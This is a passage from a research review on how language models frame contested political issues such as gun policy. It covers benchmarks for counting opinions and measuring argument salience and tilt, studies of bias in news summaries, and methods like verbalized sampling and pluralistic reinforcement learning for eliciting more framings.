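With 310 topic groups, a word that appears in only one group gets an idf of 310, while a word that appears in half gets 2. The researchers also tried deleting each argument's conclusion and keeping the premise. For the arguments in the table, that would remove everything up to "because", including most of the topic and stance.

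They scored the groups by checking whether arguments placed together shared a frame and whether arguments that shared a frame were placed together. Removing topic words raised the score for generic frames from 0.19 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect, but lowered the score for topic-specific frames from 0.48 to 0.45. The drop may be because some topic words reveal the frame. In the gun policy debate, words such as "militia" reveal the constitutional frame, but the program would probably delete them because they appear in few other debates. Rights were also among the hardest generic frames to find, with a score below 0.1.

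Language models can instead read the texts and describe the frames in words. When Kunjar and colleagues had a model write its own mpox codebook, it produced 11 frames that corresponded to five of the researchers' seven. The similarity was partly superficial. The model's "Global health cooperation" was about obstacles to getting care around the world, while the researchers' "Global relations" covered both international cooperation and putting national interests first. One model labelled articles differently depending on which of the two codebooks it used. A comparable mistake in the gun debate would be a frame called "preventing gun deaths through regulation". It sounds like the health frame, but it includes support for regulation, so it leaves out a gun owner who wants better mental health care instead of new laws.

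### Counting distinct framings

Even a good method of grouping arguments doesn't determine how many framings there are. In *Automatic Identification and Naming of Overlapping and Topic-specific Argumentation Frames*, Schindler, Aicher and colleagues (2025) improved on earlier methods by letting an argument belong to several frames. But they knew of no common way to choose the number of overlapping groups without seeing the right answer, so they averaged their results over every number from 6 to 21.

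When arguments overlap, the number of framings is ambiguous. Suppose one argument about guns concerns suicide, another concerns suicide and hospital costs, and a third concerns hospital costs alone. The second argument shares an aspect with each of the others, but the first and third have none in common, so one careful reader might count two framings and another might count three. Sorting arguments into separate groups assumes that such overlap never happens, but Schindler and colleagues cite a dataset in which this assumption fails in 21.9 percent of cases.

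In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can count opinions. They took 762 short opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a site where users list arguments for and against a claim. For each opinion, they found five related Reddit comments and had GPT-4o expand the opinion in the style of those comments. This produced five versions of each opinion, for a total of 3,810 passages of about 100 words each. People who checked 100 of the passages rated them 4.92 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original opinion.

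The benchmark has three tasks. In opinion counting, a model counts the distinct opinions in a text made by joining several passages. In opinion matching, it matches a passage to the original opinion behind it, choosing from the full list for that topic. In the polarity check, it classifies a mixed text as mainly for or against the claim. The table compares people with the best of twelve models on each measure.

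| Measure | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count of opinions | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Average counting error | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Exact opinion matched | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Correct side matched | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| Overall direction of a mixed text | 76.4% | 85.6% |

Nie and colleagues examined 47 texts in which every model had miscounted the opinions. Of the 564 answers, 71.5 percent were too high and 24.6 percent were too low. One text contained eight passages but only four opinions, because half of the passages made the same complaint about conformity in schools. The models typically gave a number much higher than four, perhaps because they counted different wordings of the same opinion as separate opinions.

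The 47 texts were the hardest ones, so overcounting may make up a smaller share of the errors on more typical texts. Some high counts may also be defensible. For example, a passage based on the opinion that trophy hunting helps conservation also mentioned benefits to local communities, which Kialo lists as a separate opinion. The reference counts themselves seem debatable, since people gave the expected number less than half the time and their average error was no smaller than the best model's. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

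Concessions caused many of the errors in the polarity check. Of 34 texts whose direction every model misjudged, 20 conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. Suppose an answer says that gun licensing would annoy hunters and wouldn't stop every trafficker, but would prevent suicides. The answer supports licensing, but a coder misled by the opening might label it as opposed. The coder might also credit the answer with the culture and crime framings, although it raises both only to set them aside.

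Errors in counting framings distort coverage scores. Suppose people frame guns in terms of rights, crime, health, culture and cost. If the software that builds the reference set treats four paraphrases of the crime framing as separate framings, the set has eight entries instead of five. An answer that discusses only crime and an answer that discusses everything except crime would then both score 50 percent, when they should score 20 and 80 percent.

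Paraphrases in the answer itself can also inflate a score. If a coder splits a text that is entirely about crime into four equal "framings", the text's effective number of frames is 4 instead of 1.

An auditor can avoid part of the problem by having people merge the paraphrases in the reference set and then having a model match passages to the finished list. The set for one issue is short enough to merge by hand, and the PERSPECTRA results suggest that models are much better at matching than at counting. The matches still need checking, since PluralEval's judge erred mostly by being too lenient.

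### Labelling the news and writing it

A model that can recognise a framing may still be bad at writing one. The closest test of this is *Left, Right, or Center?*, though it measures political direction instead of frames. Nine models labelled 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. They also summarised another 1,000 articles in four ways: faithfully, from the centre, from the left and from the right. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine, judged the direction of every summary.

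The most accurate labeller, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Some models were much better at writing summaries with a requested slant. Gemini classified 95 percent of Grok 4's left-leaning summaries as left and 83 percent of its right-leaning ones as right. For Claude's summaries, the figures were 85 and 61 percent.

The study doesn't calculate how closely the two skills are correlated, but its scores allow a rough check. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between labelling and average success with left- and right-leaning summaries is about 0.6. Most of this comes from the gap between the five commercial models and the four smaller open ones. The correlation is about 0.3 among the commercial models and slightly negative among the open ones. The open model Ministral 3 was hardly better than chance at labelling, but 72 percent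 of its left-leaning summaries passed as left, compared with 12 percent for Qwen 3, one of the two best open models at labelling. With so few models, these correlations are very uncertain, but they give little reason to use one skill as a measure of the other.

Using Gemini as the judge adds to the uncertainty. It labelled too many of the real articles as centrist, and it gave the same label to most of the summaries that missed their target. Some of the models may therefore have written more partisan summaries than their scores suggest.

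A developer who wants a model to present several framings of gun policy should test its writing directly. One way is to ask it for a paragraph in each framing, remove any headings that reveal the framing, and see whether people can tell which framing each paragraph uses.

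## How emphasis can tilt an answer that covers every side

An answer could pass that test by including a recognisable version of each framing of gun policy and still favour one. Suppose it opens with three detailed paragraphs on mass shootings and accidental deaths, then adds one sentence saying that some people see gun ownership as a right, although every right has limits. A coverage score would count both framings. But under Entman's definition of framing, which includes salience as well as selection, this answer frames guns mainly as a danger to life.

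Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, set out to measure this kind of imbalance. They define argument salience as the distribution of emphasis across the arguments an answer raises. Their test covers 28 contested topics and 243 arguments, which come from an existing collection called ArgKP. A professional debater wrote them as short "key points", up to seven for each side of a topic. The gun topic is whether to abolish the right to keep and bear arms, and it has eight key points:

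| For abolition | Against abolition |
|---|---|
| Banning guns would save lives | Gun control is ineffective |
| Gun ownership allows mass shootings and other gun violence | Gun ownership is a right |
| Guns can fall into the wrong hands | Guns are necessary for hunting and sport |
| Guns lead to accidental deaths | Gun ownership promotes self-protection |

Eight models answered a neutral question on each topic under six length conditions: limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and no limit. Each model answered five times per condition. Two Google models refused some questions about prostitution or choosing a child's sex, which left 6,645 answers.

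Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer asserted a key point, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Coverage is the share of key points that an answer asserts, so an answer that says "some say guns protect families, but they more often endanger them" gets no credit for the self-protection point. No model covered more than 58.4 percent of the key points on average, even when answers could run to 1,000 words. On a topic with eight key points, that would be four or five.

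The models had room to write more under the 1,000-word limit, where the average answer ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's coverage was 8.7 points higher than Grok's, but answers of similar length had similar coverage, so most of that gap comes from length. With no limit, six of the eight models averaged between 300 and 500 words, and answers of that length covered 42 to 50 percent of the key points, depending on the model.

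### Which arguments survive a word limit

Coverage treats an argument that appears in every answer to a question like one that appears only when there is room to spare. To tell them apart, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan looked at which key points remained when answers had to be short. They used the four limits from 50 to 200 words and counted a key point as present at a given limit if at least three of the five answers asserted it. This gave four tiers of priority, shown here with invented examples:

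| Tier | Rule | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Present at all four limits | 3 | Saving lives, in nearly every answer |
| Contextual | Present at some limits only | 2 | Gun ownership as a right, which drops out at 50 words |
| Marginal | Asserted at least once, but never in three of five answers | 1 | Hunting, in a single 200-word answer |
| Absent | Never asserted | 0 | Accidental deaths |

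The share of key points in the core tier ranged from 13.4 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 22.2 percent (Kimi K3). Between 26 and 35 percent of key points were absent.

The size of the core is a weak measure of how selective a model is. A key point belongs to the core only if it recurs across repeated answers, so models whose answers varied more had smaller cores (a rank correlation of −0.85). The size also depends on the threshold. Claude's core would shrink from 21.4 to 11.5 percent if a key point had to appear in four of five answers. Which side the high-priority arguments support is more informative.

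### Space, order and commitment

In longer answers, an argument can also gain emphasis from the space it gets. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan call this elaboration and measure it by crediting words to key points. The judge first picks out the sentences that make arguments, then assigns each of their words a role. Words that express only one key point count fully towards it, while words that serve several key points are divided equally among them. For a key point *a*,

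S(a) = distₐ + Σ lenₛ / ownsₛ,

where distₐ is the number of words that belong to *a* alone. The sum runs over the shared phrases *s* that help express *a*; lenₛ is the length of the phrase, and ownsₛ is the number of key points that share it.

In the sentence "Private gun ownership lets people hunt and protects families from intruders," the first three words serve both the hunting argument and the self-protection argument, so each gets 1.5 words. "Lets people hunt" adds three words to the hunting argument, for a total of 4.5, and "protects families from intruders" adds four to the self-protection argument, for a total of 5.5. The method doesn't count "and", hedges such as "might", or attributions such as "critics say". In a 200-word answer, the two arguments would take up 2.25 and 2.75 percent of the text.

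Two further measures are position, which records which side's argument comes first, and assertion asymmetry, which compares each side's share of the space given to all the arguments raised with its share of the space given to those the answer asserts. Suppose an answer about guns spends 50 words on each side but dismisses arguments against abolition that take up 20 of that side's words. The overall split is even, but 50 of the remaining 80 words, or 62.5 percent, favour abolition.

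### The direction of the tilt

To combine results from different topics, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan placed the two sides of each debate on a social axis, from libertarian (personal autonomy) to authoritarian (order and tradition), an economic axis, from left (state intervention) to right (free markets), or both. Two models proposed the placements, and the researchers kept those on which both models agreed and checked them. Nineteen topics are on the social axis and nine are on the economic axis, including two that are on both.

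A model's tilt is positive if it gives more weight to libertarian or left-wing key points. The list contains slightly more of these, so a model that treated every key point alike would still have a tilt of 0.040 on the social axis and 0.063 on the economic axis. The average priority tilts were 0.30 and 0.18, and the average elaboration tilts were 0.23 and 0.31. The next table subtracts the baselines from these figures:

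| Model | Priority, social | Priority, economic | Elaboration, social | Elaboration, economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
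| GLM-5.2 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Based on the reported values, the elaboration tilt appears to be the difference in space between the two sides divided by their total. If so, the average social tilt of 0.23 corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38 percent, which is a noticeable imbalance but still gives both sides substantial space.

Coverage leaned the same way, except that Grok's tilt on economic coverage was 0.048 below the baseline, which means it slightly favoured right-wing arguments relative to the list. Its tilt was just above zero before subtracting the baseline, so Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan can still place every model in the libertarian-left quadrant on all three measures.

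The order of the arguments and whether models asserted them mostly added to the imbalance. Answers opened with a libertarian argument 62.5 percent of the time and a left-wing one 57.3 percent of the time. Models dismissed 9.6 percent of the authoritarian arguments they opened with, compared with 2.0 percent of the libertarian ones. Counting only asserted arguments moved the balance by 0.07 towards the libertarian side and 0.03 towards the left, although Claude's and Grok's answers shifted very slightly to the right on economics.

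None of this shows which way the models lean on guns. Abolishing the right to bear arms counts as the authoritarian position because it restricts personal choice, so a libertarian tilt on this topic would favour gun owners. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan don't report tilts for individual topics, but they have released their data, so others could calculate those tilts.

### Other explanations for the tilt

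The economic result is the less secure of the two. Three of its nine topics are about government subsidies (for journalism, space exploration and vocational education), and none is about taxes, wages or health care. The published margins of error come from repeating the same questions, so they don't show whether nine other topics would give the same result.

The choice of topics could also explain why answers on economic topics tend to open with a left-wing argument. The left-wing side supports the proposal in six of the nine topics, so models that presented the supporting case first 72 percent of the time, whatever its politics, would open with a left-wing argument at the observed rate of 57.3 percent. This can't explain the social result. The libertarian side supports the proposal in only 10 of 19 social topics, so even always starting with the supporting side would produce a libertarian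 opening 53 percent of the time, below the observed 62.5 percent. Favoring the supporting side is also unlikely to explain the economic elaboration tilt, because giving that side 60 percent of the space on every topic would produce a tilt of about 0.07, well short of the observed 0.25 above baseline.

A fixed list of arguments can also miss some of what an answer emphasizes. The gun list has no entry for tyranny, suicide or hospital costs, so an answer that devoted a paragraph to any of them might get no credit for it. The words in a closing recommendation don't count towards any argument either, so a recommendation could influence a reader considerably without affecting the elaboration score. Sentences that commit to a position make up between 10 percent (Grok) and 23 percent (Qwen) of the models' text.

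Balance between sides can also conflict with balance between framings. All four key points for abolition are about preventing deaths or violence, while the four against it are about whether laws work, constitutional rights, hunting and self-defence. An answer that gave these five considerations equal space would devote 80 percent of its argument to the case against abolition. The measure would register a strong tilt even though the answer treated the framings evenly. An auditor interested in framing could keep the word-counting formula but add up words by framing instead of by side.

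The labels look fairly reliable. On a sample of 200 judgments about whether an answer raised a key point, Claude Haiku agreed with two human annotators slightly better than they agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.90, against 0.85). But the published figures report agreement by type of judgment, not by political side, and a judge that recognised left-wing arguments more readily than right-wing ones could create a tilt by itself. The annotators also checked the judge's word labels instead of making their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. All three main measures rely on the same judge and the same list, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent tests would be.

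As with paired prompts, unequal treatment may reflect unequal evidence. The list gives the claim that women cannot overcome physical, emotional and mental barriers in combat the same weight as the claim that they can be just as capable, but a model might have good reason to write less about one of them. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan acknowledge that they measure emphasis, not whether the emphasised arguments are sound.

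The general direction matches earlier work. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight Gemma and Qwen models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with the same two axes, in 14 languages and 300 experimental variations. Most of the models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the language, instructions and answer format strongly affected their scores. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used one English prompt template, so the direction of the tilts they measured is more credible than the exact values. Their sample also has no recent closed models, but the four open-weight models are newer and tilt the same way.

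### Holding the content constant

Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal arguments by studying news summaries, because they can control the text that a model summarises. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles, then compared the summaries. They found consistent differences, including less emphasis on Trump. The rest of each article stayed the same, so the strength of its arguments can't easily explain these differences. But the experiment used summarisers from 2023 and tested how they treated politicians, not framings.

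Other early research compared models without this control. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan describe a 2024 study in which Yejin Bang and co-workers had models write news headlines. Bang's team compared the headlines' frames, the entities they mentioned (such as people and organisations), and the sentiment towards those entities. This separates what a model writes about from how it writes about it. But a headline has little room for several arguments, so the study couldn't measure how much emphasis an answer gives each one.

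In a second study from that year, *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) collected 20,344 news articles on five divisive issues. They had four models summarise each article once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and once from a pro-Republican one, then trained software to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. The harder the default summaries are to tell from one partisan set, the closer they presumably are to it. The imbalance was largest on guns, where the gap in accuracy between the two comparisons reached 9.49 percentage points in the Democratic direction.

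This result is hard to interpret because the articles themselves may have leaned that way. If most of them focused on shootings and calls for new laws, a faithful summary would resemble the Democratic version more than the Republican one. The study doesn't show whether the models caused the lean in the default summaries.

### Summaries compared with human ones

*Frame In, Frame Out* uses human-written summaries as the standard for judging 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, most of which are now old. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning it presented the event through an identifiable interpretive lens. In one example, a human summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model's summary said the country had been hit by "a growing scandal" over meat products. Both may be accurate,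 but only the model's summary steers readers toward a particular view of the event.

Experts labelled 320 of the model-written summaries to correct for the voting models' errors. They agreed with 77.8 percent of the "framed" labels and judged 16.3 percent of the "not framed" summaries to be framed. If the vote marked 60 percent of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate would be 0.6 × 77.8 + 0.4 × 16.3, or about 53 percent.

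That is roughly the rate for human summaries of political news. Nearly all of the more capable models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, exceeded it. The rate for human summaries of health and science news was only 31 percent, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Systems trained specifically on this kind of summary produced framed summaries less often than the versions without that training, so compressing an article into a sentence need not lead to higher framing rates.

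*Frame In, Frame Out* doesn't record which frame a summary used or which side it helped. The higher rates could mean that models added a variety of interpretations, or that they kept adding the same one. The experts also checked only model-written summaries, so the correction may be less accurate for human-written ones.

### What AI browsers do to slanted articles

The most recent evidence seems to show the opposite. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They collected summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, ranging from MSNBC to Fox News, and had GPT-5.2 rate each article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

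On average, the browsers' summaries were less slanted than the originals for 28.3 percent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of right-leaning ones. Summaries of neutral articles were neutral 94.7 percent of the time. The browsers therefore reduced slant much more often than they introduced it, although most summaries of slanted articles were at least as slanted as the originals. Some of the reduction may come from brevity, since a short text has less room for loaded phrases. Comparing the browsers' summaries with human summaries of the same length would help test this.

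The browsers treated partisan stances less evenly. They toned down 41.2 percent of articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6 percent of those that criticised them. For Democrats, the figures were 34.9 and 33.3 percent. When Xia and colleagues read a sample, they found that praise often depended on word choice and selective quotation, which a summary can easily drop. Criticism was often the substance of the article, so an accurate summary had to keep it. They don't think this fully explains the difference, particularly in Edge, whose summaries were less slanted than the originals for 53 percent of right-leaning articles but only 34 percent of left-leaning ones. Edge also introduced its summaries as "neutral" for 6.6 percent of articles that favoured Republicans, compared with 1.9 percent of those that favoured Democrats.

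The difference was reversed for articles about guns, where 36 percent of left-leaning articles and 28 percent of right-leaning ones received more neutral summaries. The sample had only 162 gun articles, so this gap may be due to chance.

Summarizing can also make a balanced article more one-sided. Of the articles with a neutral tone, 8.8 percent received negative summaries. In the cases the team examined where all three browsers gave a neutral article a negative summary, the summaries typically kept the criticism and dropped the context that softened it. A summary of an article about gun licensing, for instance, could become negative without inventing any facts if it kept a sheriff's complaint about the paperwork and dropped his remark that the system works well overall.

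These results are compatible with the higher framing rates in *Frame In, Frame Out* because the two studies use different standards. Suppose a columnist writes an angry article calling gun owners accomplices to murder, and a browser's summary calmly says that the columnist blames gun owners for violent crime. The summary counts as an improvement in the browser study because it is less slanted than the article. But it still presents guns only as a matter of crime, and a human editor might have written a sentence with no framing.

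Neither study contradicts Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's finding of a tilt in answers to open questions. A summary takes most of its arguments from the article, while a model answering an open question has to choose the arguments and how much space to give each one. A model that does well on summaries may therefore still tilt its answer when someone asks it about gun control.

Removing a framing isn't always an improvement. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) describes a summarising method that preserves more of an article's moral framing without lowering the summary's overall quality. If a hunter writes that teaching a child to shoot safely is a parent's duty, a summary that mentions only "family participation in shooting sports" sounds neutral but leaves out the argument. A better summary would keep the word "duty" and attribute the view to the hunter.

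## Methods for getting models to present more framings

A user can often get more framings from a model by asking for them. Fu and colleagues gave several models two prompts about the same moral situations. The first asked for a one-paragraph analysis, and the second asked for a detailed analysis from "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints". On a 100-point measure of how well an answer matched a reference set of perspectives, Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 16.6 with the first prompt and 27.2 with the second, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 21.0 and 27.3. Some of the gain may come from longer answers, since the first prompt allowed only one paragraph.

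The wording of the request matters. The six viewpoints are close to generic frames, so the longer prompt is a request for different framings, whereas asking for the pros and cons of gun control is a request for only two stances. Vague requests are also unreliable. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) found that telling models to reflect diverse values and perspectives did not consistently improve coverage, and the answers often followed a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template.

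### Sampling many answers and combining them

Sorensen and colleagues suggested drawing several answers from a model, possibly with a prompt that encourages variety, and training a model to synthesize them all. They offered this as a direction for research and didn't test it. For example, a developer could ask a model a question about gun policy twenty times, list the framings that appear, and have the model write one answer that includes them all.

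The number of samples needed depends on how rare a framing is. If it appears in a share *p* of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A framing that appears in 20 percent of a model's answers has a better than 90 percent chance of appearing at least once in 11 samples. A framing that appears in 1 percent of answers needs 230 samples to have the same chance. Fine-tuning can make a framing that much rarer, so repeated sampling may require the most samples for the models that need it most.

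Developers can also make the samples more varied by raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, or by assigning the model a different persona each time. Majer and colleagues tried both when generating book reviews. Personas made GPT-4.1's reviews less repetitive, but new reviews added little after about the first hundred. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in different languages gives broader coverage of cultural knowledge and values.

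Varying a response's plan may be more useful for framing than varying its wording. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method that calls the model twice. The first call produces a short plan at a high temperature, and the second turns the plan into a full response at the normal temperature. If each plan for the gun question were a framing, a developer could discard repeated plans before generating the full answers.

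### Verbalized sampling

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for several responses in one prompt, each with an estimated probability, such as five jokes about coffee. They argue that this gives more variety because the most typical set of five jokes contains a range, whereas the most typical single joke is always the same. To get more unusual responses, a user can ask only for ones with a probability below, say, 0.01.

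They compared this method with asking for one response at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. The table gives an automatic diversity score out of 100 and, below it, people's ratings from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
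| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list, without probabilities, provides 59 to 89 percent of the gain by the automatic score. When people judged the results, the probabilities accounted for more of the gain on poems and stories, but almost none of it on jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as or worse than simply asking for all the answers. On one set of questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers with the simple request and 87.2 percent when it also gave probabilities. The figures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 92.4 and 93.8 percent.

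Asking for a list is therefore the sensible first step, and asking for probabilities is optional. The probabilities also don't measure public opinion. A figure of 0.05 next to the hunting framing is the model's rough estimate of how likely that response is, not the share of Americans who think about guns that way.

The method needs no training and works with any chatbot, but quality fell somewhat for smaller models and also fell when one prompt asked for too many responses. *Verbalized Sampling* covers creative writing, simulated dialogue, mathematics questions and open-ended questions with several valid answers, but not the framing of political issues. Its diversity score measures distance in meaning, so five answers that all frame guns as a crime issue could score well by taking different positions. The user would also have to read five answers unless the model combined them.

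### Models that speak for communities

Instead of relying on one model's range, Feng and colleagues combine several models. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune six copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on news and social media text with left, centre or right leanings.
2. Have each of these "community models" comment on the user's question.
3. Give all six comments to a larger model, which writes a single answer.

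They tested it on situations paired with lists of relevant values and measured how many of those values an answer reflected. Coverage was 27.8 percent higher than with the strongest alternative when Llama 2 13B wrote the final answer, and 50.3 percent higher when ChatGPT did. These are relative gains, and the answers still reflected only about 15 percent of the listed values with Llama 2 and 29 percent with ChatGPT. Adding community models trained on cultural texts from different continents raised those figures to 25 and 38 percent. All of these models are now several generations old.

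On average, the final answer reflected only 51.2 percent of the community models' comments, and 33.8 percent of its sentences contained material that no comment had supplied. If six comments on guns each raised a different framing, about three of those framings might appear in the answer. The method also requires running seven models for every question.

The six communities differ in political leaning, so the method is better suited to widening the range of stances than the range of framings. Left-leaning and right-leaning writers often frame guns differently, but the procedure doesn't ensure that any of the six communities will mention suicide.

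Later results were less favourable. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested seven main models on health questions. With six of them, Modular Pluralism covered fewer values than the main model alone. Average coverage across all seven was 20.3 percent with the community models and 26.9 percent without them.

VISPA starts from a list of 31 values, including security, tradition, utilitarianism and honour. Software picks the six that seem most relevant to the question. For each one, the system shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with that value and has the model write a comment. A main model then combines the comments. Average coverage on the health questions was 36.4 percent. Starting from values comes closer to widening framings, because someone who starts from security and someone who starts from tradition are likely to raise different considerations about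 guns, whichever side they take.

However, VISPA's advantage over simpler methods isn't consistent. On a more general set of questions, VISPA covered 30.3 percent of values with Llama 2 13B, while Ethos, which only prompts a model to play different roles, covered 30.0 percent. VISPA also needs a model whose internal activity the developer can change, though a closed model can write the final answer.

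A developer might be able to produce the separate comments without fine-tuning community models. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used a base model to identify which answers represent a political group by searching for the set of labels that best predict one another. Another model then used those answers as examples when it wrote on the group's behalf. On OvertonBench's questions, an LLM judge gave the results 4.29 out of 5 for representing their group, compared with 4.44 when the examples came from human ratings.

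This method steers a model towards one group at a time, so an answer with several framings would still need a step to combine them. On opinion-poll questions, the method helped with Democrats and Republicans but not with independents. People whose views don't follow a party line may be the most likely to hold a framing that neither side uses.

### Training a model to present several views

Training can make a model present a range of views without being asked. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) did this with only 300 examples in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Four writers at Google wrote questions and answers about controversial American topics, with links to sources, and annotators rated each answer's neutrality from 0 to 5. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to adjust a small part of a model.

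The model's overall neutrality was 99.1 percent, compared with 97.1 percent for the strongest alternative. Its answers included supporting details 85 percent of the time (versus 60 percent) and avoided oversimplification 91 percent of the time (versus 69 percent). It did equally well on 30 topics that were not in the training data.

These gains are in how well a model presents views, not in how many it finds. The writers kept answers to one or two paragraphs and accepted that the answers would not be exhaustive. An answer about lowering the drinking age scored a 4 for giving one short case on each side. Hoffmann and colleagues say they do not address how to source the perspectives.

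Other training methods aim to make a model's answers to the same question more varied. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare responses when selecting training data, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many different valid outputs. A person who asks about guns only once might not notice the improvement, because they see only one answer.

### Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning

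Fu and colleagues trained models by rewarding them for including more perspectives in a single answer. They built a reference set of perspectives for each question from ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations. A language model had written the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation, and people had checked them. Fu and colleagues rewrote each entry to begin "In the perspective of", followed by a name such as personal freedom and a short explanation.

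About half of the 31,028 original situations contained duplicate perspectives. Software flagged pairs of perspectives with similar meanings, and the language model Qwen3-14B judged each pair three times. The researchers removed one perspective from any pair it classified as duplicates at least twice. Qwen3-14B then wrote new perspectives for situations that had only three or four left, and people reviewed and edited them. The final set has 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each, and 91 percent have no duplicates, up from 48 percent.

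The researchers call these "human reference perspectives", but language models wrote most of them. Checking that a perspective is plausible also doesn't show that anyone holds it.

Training had two stages. A model first imitated 16,000 examples by Qwen3-14B, each containing a list of perspectives and then a readable summary. It then practised on 12,000 situations. For each one, it wrote several responses, and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a response depends mainly on

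coverage = matched reference perspectives / all reference perspectives

uniqueness = distinct perspectives listed / all perspectives listed.

A similarity model matches perspectives in the response with those in the reference set. Two perspectives match only if each is the other's closest counterpart and their similarity is at least 0.70. Both then leave the pool, so one vague sentence can't match several references. A response can receive up to 1.5 points for coverage, in steps of 0.3, up to 0.3 for uniqueness, and another 0.2 for correct formatting.

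Suppose the reference set for gun policy were rights, crime, suicide, hunting and cost. Leaving out the points for formatting, the rewards would be:

| Perspectives in the response | Coverage | Uniqueness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights, crime, suicide | 3/5 | 3/3 | 1.5 |
| The same three, plus crime in other words | 3/5 | 3/4 | 1.3 |
| The same three, plus one that nobody holds | 3/5 | 4/4 | 1.5 |
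| Rights, crime, suicide, hunting | 4/5 | 4/4 | 1.8 |
| All five | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.8 |

The coverage reward doesn't penalize invented perspectives, and one might match a reference by luck, so guessing can raise the model's reward. A real framing that the reference set lacks, such as guns as a check on tyranny, gets no more reward than an invented one. The reward also reaches its maximum at 80 percent coverage, so adding the fifth perspective doesn't increase it. The reward would need a term for validity to discourage invention.

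A published sample response suggests that this problem occurs in practice. When asked about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, a trained model listed 13 perspectives. It listed respect for the rule of law separately from the duty to uphold the law, and the right to property separately from the duty not to steal. It also included the possibility that the theft might invade the privacy of officials or citizens, though few people would say the dispute is about privacy. Still, the perspectives are mostly reasons and values rather than positions for and against, so the method is aimed at widening the range of framings.

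Fu and colleagues trained four small models and compared them with larger ones on situations from their own dataset. A separate model produced the scores by estimating how strongly each answer implied each reference perspective. GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 are from OpenAI. The version of Modular Pluralism they tested used Qwen3-14B to write its answers.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt for several viewpoints | After training |
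|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | – | 34.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 39.2 | – |
| Modular Pluralism | – | 39.2 | – |

All four trained models beat GPT-5.4, but the test favoured them. They had been trained on the same dataset, which consists of values, rights and duties. GPT-5.4 was given none of those examples, and its prompt directed it towards historical, technical and future-oriented viewpoints instead. The training reward and the test used different scoring models but the same kind of reference perspectives, so a model could score well by learning the dataset's patterns.

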